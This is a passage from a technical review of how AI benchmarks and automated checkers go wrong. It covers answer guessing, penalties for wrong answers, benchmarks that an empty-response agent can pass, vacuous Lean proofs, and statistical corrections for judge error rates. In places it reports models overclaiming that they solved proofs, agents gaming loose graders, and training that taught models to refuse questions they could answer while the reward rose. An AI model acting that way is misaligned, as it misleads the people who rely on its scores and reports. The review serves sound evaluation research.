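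The result also depends on how strict the reader is. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model to audit solutions, with instructions to count random guessing, skipped steps and any arithmetic error as flaws. A solver who skips an obvious step has not necessarily guessed, so a strict audit will find more flawed solutions than lucky guesses.

Proof problems are a harder test because graders mark the reasoning itself. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced olympiad competitors graded each solution out of 7. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less. At the time, leading models were matching top human competitors on contests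 that check only the final answer.

This comparison doesn't show what share of those right final answers were guesses. The olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, so models would probably have done worse on them even without having to write proofs. But the graders saw habits that a final-answer check would miss. Models often worked out a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, as in the example of the circle. They also called crucial steps trivial without proving them, and almost always claimed to have solved the problem. In one case, a model called QwQ correctly deduced that every even number satisfied the condition in problem 5, but gave the wrong final answer by putting only the number 2 in its answer box.

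These scores were soon out of date. The January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0 points, and the May version scored six times as much. However, the May version came out after the problems were public and may have been trained on their solutions. Among models released before the contest, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest, with 10.3 points.

Reading solutions takes expert time, and the models available then were poor substitutes for human graders. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded QwQ's proofs 23.8 points, while the human graders gave them 1.2. Another model, o4-mini, came much closer to the human grades but was biased in favour of solutions by OpenAI's models.

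### Making guesses cost something

A benchmark can also discourage guessing by changing how it scores answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a solver should never say "I don't know", because any guess has some chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, score responses this way. They argue that developers choose and tune models to do well on such tests, and that this is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence.

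They propose penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. A solver whose answer is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) therefore makes abstaining the better choice when the solver's confidence is below *t*.

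| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | Expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 25% sure | 0.47 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.00 |

With a penalty of 1/3 point for each wrong answer, a blind guess among four options averages zero points. The penalty also reproduces the correction for guessing when the solver answers every question, since 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones give 70 − 30/3 = 60 points. A solver who can rule out even one option should still guess. Several human exams have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. The rule itself is old, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits it to the engineer C. K. Chow. Kalai and colleagues add the proposals that the test should state the penalty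 in each question, as an exam paper does, and that established benchmarks should adopt this instead of leaving it to specialised ones.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. For GPT-5 this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the version without the safeguard higher, even though it made three times as many errors. The other three models also lost accuracy with the safeguard. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

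This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in existing models comes from benchmark scoring. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules.

Penalties also have practical problems. A response with the right answer and bad reasoning still gets full marks, so a penalty does nothing about the faulty doubling rule if the solver is sure of it. Users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test that states a threshold is unlike ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead applies a penalty of 4 without telling the systems under test, to measure their default behavior. Kalai and colleagues object that with a hidden penalty, which model scores best depends on an arbitrary number.

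A bigger problem is that models may not follow the stated rule. In the SimpleQA test, the four leading models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models hardly abstained more often as penalties rose, even when their stated confidence implied they should.

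Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstentions by only 0.8 points. Without it, some models made inconsistent choices on up to 40% of questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. A rise in abstentions may therefore be a reaction to the wording of the prompt. Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of its confidence. The number of answers then fell as the threshold rose, but a correction fitted to one set of questions worked less well on another.

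Abstaining can also hide differences between solvers. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses a penalty of 9 on engineering-style problems, some of which are impossible to solve as stated. A reply of "cannot solve" earns 0 whether the model has found the flaw or given up, so only the model's stated reason can distinguish the two cases.

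Using the penalty as a training reward can also teach a model to refuse every question, because a model that loses points on average by answering can raise its average to zero by refusing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that within ten training steps, models trained this way stopped answering questions they could still solve. The average reward rose throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

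## What do format checks and proof checkers certify?

Format checks make almost no mistakes about the property they test. A parser can determine exactly whether text is valid JSON (a standard data format), a compiler can determine whether code follows the rules of its language, and a simple search can determine whether a reply contains a citation. But output that passes may still contain wrong data, code that does the wrong thing, or a citation that doesn't support the claim. A model that refuses every question can still pass a check that its replies are valid JSON.

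Suppose a checker detects without error whether a response has tags around its reasoning, and 95% of both correct and wrong responses have them. As a test of correctness, the checker has a false-positive rate of 95% and a false-negative rate of 5%, so its Youden's J is 1 − 0.95 − 0.05 = 0. If 30% of all responses are correct, so are 30% of the accepted ones. J is 0 whenever correct and wrong responses pass equally often, however exact the check is.

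### Format checks as gates

Some properties are necessary for correctness. A program that doesn't compile can't do its job, so a compile check never rejects a correct program. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are correct, and 140 of the 700 wrong ones don't compile. The check removes those 140, so they don't need to be tested. But a developer who treated compiling as evidence of correctness would accept the other 860, of which 65% are wrong.

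A gate does harm if the property isn't really necessary, as when a checker rejects right answers for lacking a box.

DeepSeek's training program added the tag reward to the accuracy reward instead of using the tag check as a gate. If each reward is worth 1 point, a wrong answer with tags gets the same total as a right answer without them, whereas a gate would give both 0. The tag reward matters mainly while some responses still lack the tags. Once all 16 responses to a question have them, each gets the same extra point, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

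According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the tags were meant to set the reasoning apart from the answer so that people could read and analyse it. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model sometimes mixed languages. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

When a reward combines format and accuracy, a higher score after training may come partly from better formatting. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend comparing the model with one trained on the format reward alone, especially since some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

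### Passing by doing nothing

In τ-bench, a model acts as a customer-service agent that can look up and change records in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The checker counts these tasks as solved if the database is unchanged at the end, so it passes both an agent that correctly refuses and one that never replies.

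Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that impossible tasks make up 38% of τ-bench's airline section and 6% of its retail section. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible tasks, since passing them all would have given it at least 38%.

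Others have since corrected many of the airline tasks. The *Benchmark* page from Princeton's HAL offers a cleaned set that keeps 26 of the original 50. Its listed reasons for excluding tasks include wrong answer keys and requests about past dates, but not that an agent can pass by doing nothing. *𝜏³-Bench*, an announcement by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports further corrections and tighter criteria but doesn't mention this fault either. A sample task from the intermediate version, in EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, lists no expected actions but adds the criterion that the agent should refuse to cancel a booking. A silent agent would fail if the grader enforces that criterion, but pass if it only compares databases.

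Zhu and colleagues found similar faults in other benchmarks. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the reference answer to some questions is "N/A", and the language model judging the answers accepted an empty reply. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. This raised measured performance by 32.5 points.

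The researchers turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task can be solved only with the skill it is meant to measure, whether passing the check means the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report known weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their checks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

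### Three responses to try first

A developer can catch many of these faults by running a constant response through the checker on every task, along with the usual reference and empty responses.

| Response | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: no text, code or action | fails | the checker rewards doing nothing |
| Constant: the same answer or refusal every time | passes only where it happens to be right | the checker rewards a fixed form or phrase |
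| Reference: the author's own solution | passes | the reference, the checker or the environment is faulty |

The scores of the empty and constant responses should appear beside the models' scores, so that readers can see that 35% is below the 38% an empty response gets.

The controls catch different faults. An empty response would not have revealed the problem with CVE-Bench's log check, because it contains no command and would have failed the check. A constant response that sent the command to every site without attacking anything could have revealed it. The reference response needs to be rerun over time, because tasks that use live websites can break when the sites change. This happened to 13 of 46 tasks in the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and lowered one agent's measured score by 28 points.

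*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies the reference control twice to each coding task. The reference patch must pass the original tests, and a reference implementation must pass formal verification. Language models then look for counterexamples that the two controls missed.

### What a proof checker guarantees

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of a formal statement, that statement is true, provided that the kernel has no bugs and the axioms (the statements Lean accepts without proof) are sound. However, the formal statement may misrepresent the original problem.

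People can inspect a small kernel closely, which makes the first condition easier to trust. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which nobody reviews the mathematical proofs. The researchers rely on the kernel and check that each theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Some proof checkers can accept proofs of false statements. *Keel* (2026) reports that one built to run inside the Linux operating system accepted certain steps without properly checking them. The researchers used this flaw to prove a false equation in 13 steps, and one false equation is enough to make such a checker accept a proof of anything. Their formally verified replacement rejected the forged proofs.

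Axioms can be wrong too. In Lean, the line `axiom h : P` makes the system accept P without proof, so anyone can "prove" P by citing h. Mathematicians sometimes assume published results instead of proving them again. For *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), researchers used a GPT-6 Astra agent to check the results they had assumed for errors, and it found wrong claims in two of the sources. The researchers then replaced assumptions with formal proofs, one source at a time.

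The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in one proof-search command could make Lean finish without an error even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identifies at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug.

### True statements about nothing

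A theorem can be true only because its conditions contradict each other:

```lean
theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) :
    x = 7 := by omega
```

Lean correctly accepts a proof that any whole number both below and above 0 equals 7. Its arithmetic procedure `omega` combines the two conditions into 0 < 0, which is false, and anything follows from a falsehood. No number meets both conditions, so there can be no counterexample, and logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The same proof works if the 7 is replaced with an 8.

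Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a less obvious case from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N places, where N is the smallest such period and is at least 3. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence, because shifting by 0 places changes nothing. A model could therefore derive a contradiction in a few lines and skip the combinatorics. Applying the condition only to positive numbers below N fixes the error.

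A proof that relies only on contradictory conditions works for any conclusion. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, test for such proofs mechanically by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and checking whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the conditions probably contradict each other. Mei and Douglas added this test after a language model judged a statement faithful even though its conditions were contradictory. The test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

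### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of them came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory conditions.

Both numbers are counts of findings, not of faulty problems. The versions overlap, and one problem can produce several findings. Half of the proven findings (199 of 398) are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Most of the rest of the 4,833 findings are warnings, for example about a possible division by zero, which Lean defines as 0. The researchers examined 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

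The automatic checks also miss many faults, because they can't compare a formal statement with the problem in words. They proved only five faults in a version of ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems. A separate audit, whose labels Mei and Douglas use, classed 204 of 367 original ProofNet statements as incorrect translations.

Some mistranslations make a problem easier and others make it impossible. These examples come from the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

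| Original problem | Fault in the formal version | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prove an inequality and find when the two sides are equal | omits the second part | inflates |
| Find f(4, 1981) for a given function | asks only for a rule relating successive values of f(4, y) | inflates |
| Find the day t from 1 to 6 on which t² − 12t + 180 = 160 | uses numbers that can't be negative | deflates |
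| Show that the midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different ones | allows all the points to coincide | deflates |

In the third example, the right answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 4 − 24 gives 0 and the total is 180. The formal claim that t = 2 is the solution is therefore false, so no model can prove it.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected 20 unprovable problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterwards, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina solved two. Stronger models would presumably gain more, as they do when someone corrects a wrong answer key. But repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the models' pass rates. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on scores can partly cancel out.

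*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified software, handles impossible tasks by also accepting a machine-checked proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications conflict. These faults in the task then don't count as failures by the model.

### When a model writes the statement

If the model itself translates the problem into Lean, successful compilation shows only that the resulting statement is well formed. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements. Of these, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but two language models used as judges accepted only 131 (57.7%) as faithful. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled did not match the original. Showing the agent Lean's error messages helped it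 produce more translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of this gain as unfaithful.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. A later review classed only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors, but the reviewers were language models and included Claude Opus 5.5.

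A complete checker, which translates a response into Lean and then proves the translation, can therefore be much less reliable than Lean's kernel. Gupta and Joshi cite one such system with a precision of 84.5%.

Mei and Douglas try to catch more mistranslations by combining several checks. One model translates the formal statement back into English, and another compares the result with the original. A program also tests equations at sample points and looks for vacuous proofs. A statement must pass every check that applies to it. They tested this on 471 statements about special functions, including some they had deliberately made wrong.

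| | GPT-5.5 alone | Combined checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements accepted | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 |
| Correct statements rejected | 32 of 182 | 82 of 182 |
| Precision | 84.3% | 95.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The combined checks have the lower J because they reject nearly half of the correct statements. They may still suit a shared library of theorems, where other people will build on the accepted statements and an expert can review the rejected ones.

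## How can a checker's error rates be estimated without a gold standard?

Mei and Douglas could calculate the error rates of their combined checks because they knew which of their 471 statements were wrong. Medical researchers use the term "gold standard" for a test that settles such questions beyond doubt. Someone grading a million responses has no such test for all of them, but can often pay experts to label a few hundred.

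### Correcting a score with a few hundred labels

A checker accepts most of the correct responses and some of the wrong ones, so

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives: observed rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate, where J is Youden's J. Therefore

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / J

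Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Suppose a checker accepts 62% of a model's responses, and on a labelled sample it has a false-positive rate of 8% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Then J is 1 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.82, and the estimated share of responses that are actually correct is (0.62 − 0.08) / 0.82 ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

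The raw score is too low in this case, but the same checker would give too high a score to a model whose true rate is below 44%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel only when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, which is 44% for this checker. Above that rate, the raw score is always too low.

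They also give the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Let p be the observed rate among n graded responses and θ the corrected rate. Let f be the false-positive rate, measured on m₀ wrong responses, and g the false-negative rate, measured on m₁ correct ones. The standard error is about

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² g(1 − g)/m₁ ) / J

With 1,000 graded responses and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is 66% plus or minus 6 points. Grading unlimited responses would narrow it only to plus or minus 5 points, because there would still be few labels. In the next table, the true rate is still 66% and the sample sizes are the same, but the checker is worse.

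| Both error rates | Youden's J | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | ± 5 points |
| 10% | 0.8 | ± 7 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | ± 11 points |
| 30% | 0.4 | ± 18 points |
| 40% | 0.2 | ± 39 points |

Expert labels on 200 randomly chosen responses, without the checker, would also give an interval of about plus or minus 7 points. At these sample sizes, a corrected score is therefore more precise than the labels alone only if J is above about 0.8.

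Labels give a less precise estimate of the error rate if they come from only a few problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same problem, though part of it may reflect how hard the problems were. With that correlation, labelling eight responses to each of 25 problems gives about the same precision as 42 independent labels, or 200 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). Labelling one response to each of 200 problems avoids this loss of precision.

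The correction can also give impossible values when one error rate is estimated from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an audit of recommendations in which the labelled sample for one catalogue contained only three items from outside that catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

A larger sample can leave a similar problem when the true rate is low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. That is an error rate of 3.2%, but the actual figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the judge had called 5% of a large collection similar, the corrected share would be about 2% assuming a 3.2% error rate, nearly 5% assuming 1%, and negative assuming 9%.

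### When the error rates change between models

The correction assumes that the checker's error rates in the labelled sample also apply to the responses being graded. If they do, a developer can label one model's responses and reuse the two rates for every other model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro questions. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 on one model's mathematics answers and 0.67 on another's, so the assumption was reasonable for mathematics. But on the same two models' biology answers, its J was 0.18 and 0.53.

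Such a difference can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%. The judge rejects 40% of A's correct responses and accepts 40% of its incorrect ones, while both rates are 30% for B. It therefore accepts 54% of A's responses and 56% of B's. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives the right accuracy for A, 70%, but gives (0.56 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 80% for B, so the worse model appears to lead by 10 points. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the biology data, with a confidence interval that excluded the true direction, and recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing any labels between them.

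Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the experts' average and adds the difference between the checker's acceptance rate on the unlabelled responses and its rate on the labelled ones. Suppose experts judge 64% of 200 random responses correct, the checker accepts 60% of those 200, and it accepts 62% of another 10,000. The estimate is 64 + (62 − 60) = 66%. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the checker is useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is close to the experts' average. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method doesn't divide by J, so it performed much better with poor judges in Fiedler's simulations. But it needs labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the labelled responses are of a different kind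 from the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for such a difference as long as the checker's two error rates are the same in both groups.

### Labelling only what the checker accepted

Developers often use the checker's verdict to choose which responses to label. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 responses are correct, and the checker has the same error rates as before, 8% and 10%. Because someone plans to train on the accepted responses, experts label half of them but only one in twenty of the rejected ones.

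| | Experts find correct | Experts find wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (2,860 labelled) | 2,700 | 160 |
| Rejected (214 labelled) | 30 | 184 |

Calculating the error rates directly from this table gives a false-negative rate of 30 / 2,730 = 1.1% and a false-positive rate of 160 / 344 = 46.5%. Both rates are badly wrong, even though every label is right. Medical researchers call this error verification bias.

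Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that divides each count by the share of responses that the experts labelled. This gives 5,400 and 320 in the top row and 600 and 3,680 in the bottom row, and therefore the correct error rates of 600 / 6,000 = 10% and 320 / 4,000 = 8%.

Precision needs no correction, because it uses only the accepted responses. But *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this holds only if the choice of cases to verify depends on the test result alone. If the experts chose to check the rejected responses that looked most likely to be correct, 30 out of 214 would overstate the share of rejections that were mistakes.

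Reweighting works only if the experts label some responses from every row. If they label only accepted responses, they can estimate the checker's precision but neither of its error rates. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar gap because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

### Building responses that are known to be right or wrong

A developer can avoid labelling by constructing responses whose correctness is already known, as Xin did by rewriting reference answers. The developer then has to adjust the error rates for how often each form of answer occurs in real responses. If 5% of a model's correct answers had stray spaces or punctuation, the rejection rates that Xin measured would give Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration a false-negative rate of about 4.5%, compared with 20.1% in Xin's test.

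Constructed wrong answers can also be unrealistic. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM's false-positive rate of 2.0% comes from artificially corrupted responses, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

For test suites, the usual way of constructing wrong responses is mutation analysis, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed in 1978. A program makes small changes to a correct solution, and the developer counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail the tests. Take the full leap-year rule:

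```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The suite again tests 2023, 2024 and 2000.

| Change to the function | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | 2023 |
| `or` becomes `and` | 2024 |
| `!= 0` becomes `== 0` | 2024 |
| delete `or year % 400 == 0` | 2000 |
| keep only `year % 4 == 0` | none |
| 400 becomes 200 | none |

The suite catches four of the six mutants, and adding a test for 1800 would catch the other two. A test for 1900 would catch the mutant that checks only divisibility by 4, but it would miss the one that uses 200 in place of 400, which gives the right answer for 1900.

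Some mutants are still correct. Changing 100 to 25, for example, has no effect, because a year divisible by 4 is divisible by 25 exactly when it is divisible by 100. No test can catch this mutant, so counting it as a miss would make the suite look worse than it is. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can find all such mutants.

DeMillo and colleagues assumed that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, and that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. In a 2014 study of Java programs, René Just and colleagues tested whether mutants, which are copies of a program with planted faults, are a good substitute for real faults. Suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after controlling for coverage, although some real faults had no counterpart among the mutants. The share of mutants a suite misses is therefore useful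 for comparing suites. It is a weaker estimate of the false-positive rate on a language model's code, because a model may misread the task and write code that differs from the reference solution by much more than a small change.

Planted errors can still reveal faults that other methods miss. Rajan had an agent try to cheat the graders of 61 scientific tasks, and it never succeeded. But altering the reference solutions' outputs exposed some checks that were too loose.

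### Comparing several solutions to one task

Differential testing runs two or more programs on the same input and compares their outputs. If the input has only one correct output, two programs that give different outputs can't both be right, even if nobody knows the answer.

Suppose ten programs pass a test suite. On a new input, seven return 9, two return 8 and one returns 0. At most seven can be correct, so the suite's precision on this task is at most 70%. It could be much lower, because the seven may share a mistake.

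Comparing programs is more informative when one of them is the reference solution. Rajan ran the reference patch twice on each input and discarded any input on which the two results differed, so that random output wouldn't count as a fault. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write wrong patches without seeing the start of the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing attempts turned out to be the reference patch. Without the comparison, all 28 would have been mistaken for wrong patches that the tests failed to catch.

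The reference itself can be wrong. In 15 of the training cases that Rajan's first reviewer judged harmless, the model's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the accuracy of several imperfect checkers from how often they agree. Suppose checkers A, B and C grade the same responses. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

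Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they have accuracies a and b and make errors independently, this happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If each also errs equally often in both directions, its Youden's J is twice its accuracy minus 1, and the expression rearranges to

J of one checker × J of the other = 2 × agreement − 1

The three products are therefore 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's J, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's J is therefore 0.8, B's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and C's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. The accuracies of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

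Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreements, since reversing every verdict doesn't change which checkers agree. Choosing between the two solutions requires a third assumption, that each checker does better than chance.

All of this depends heavily on the first two assumptions. The next table shows what the calculation gives when they fail.

| Situation | True accuracies of A, B, C | Calculated accuracies |
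|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| All three are sound, and half of the responses are correct | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.86, 0.89, 0.81 |
| All three are wrong on the same 10% of responses | 0.81, 0.72, 0.63 | 0.90, 0.83, 0.74 |
| Only A and B are wrong on the same 10% | 0.81, 0.72, 0.70 | 0.93, 0.81, 0.64 |

Sound checkers always agree about wrong responses because they all reject them, and the calculation wrongly counts this agreement as accuracy. It even ranks B above A. Strict answer matchers are nearly sound, so they come close to this case. Complete checkers cause the same problem with correct responses, which they all accept.

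When all the checkers fail on the same cases, they agree more often but are less accurate, so each looks about 10 points more accurate than it is. If only two of them share these failures, those two look more accurate than they are and the independent one looks less accurate. Statisticians had already studied this problem in medical tests, for example in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994).

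### Counting what the data can determine

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate error rates without assuming that errors are equally likely in both directions. Their method first calculates each checker's two error rates by treating the majority verdict as correct. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each response is correct, recalculates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the true class of each response, correct or incorrect, is hidden.

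The probabilities can differ a lot from the result of a simple vote. If three checkers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and half of the responses are correct, a response that only the most accurate checker accepts has a 49% chance of being correct, although the vote is two to one against it.

Three checkers are enough to estimate error rates without a gold standard, but two are too few if they grade only one group of responses. Two checkers produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies add up to 1. That leaves three independent frequencies for estimating five unknowns: two error rates for each checker and the share of correct responses. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two checkers are enough if they grade two groups with different shares of correct responses and each checker's error rates are the same in both groups.

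| Checkers | Groups | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

A false model can fit perfectly when there are only as many frequencies as unknowns. Extra frequencies can show that it doesn't fit.

Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 sanatorium patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

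The method is harder to apply to checkers. Easy and hard problems would make two groups with different shares of correct responses, but a checker's error rates often rise with difficulty, so they would often differ between the groups. Grouping responses by the model that wrote them has the same problem, as Fiedler's biology results show. Hui and Walter say that independent errors are plausible for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A unit test and a language model reading the code might make independent errors, but two language models probably wouldn't.

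Some methods allow errors to overlap. If e₁ and e₂ are two checkers' error rates and e₁₂ is how often both are wrong together, their agreement is always

1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Three checkers give three of these equations but six unknowns, so estimating the error rates requires another constraint. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) look for error rates that reproduce the observed agreement with as little dependence between checkers as possible. Their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on two real datasets. Favoring little dependence would give misleading estimates when the checkers' errors overlap heavily.

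### Language models that share mistakes

Language models share many of their errors. In Kohli's test, a majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of one set of sentence pairs, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy, but across four datasets neither closed more than 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that models what the judges have in common and beats majority voting on most benchmarks, so better ways of combining verdicts may still help somewhat.

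More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

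Adding judges that make more independent errors is of limited use if they are much less accurate. Leading models shared few errors with small open models (a correlation of only 0.07), and adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

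Using different types of judge doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training habits could explain this, but so could unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, in which case some of the judgments counted as errors may not be wrong.

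### Bounds that need weaker assumptions

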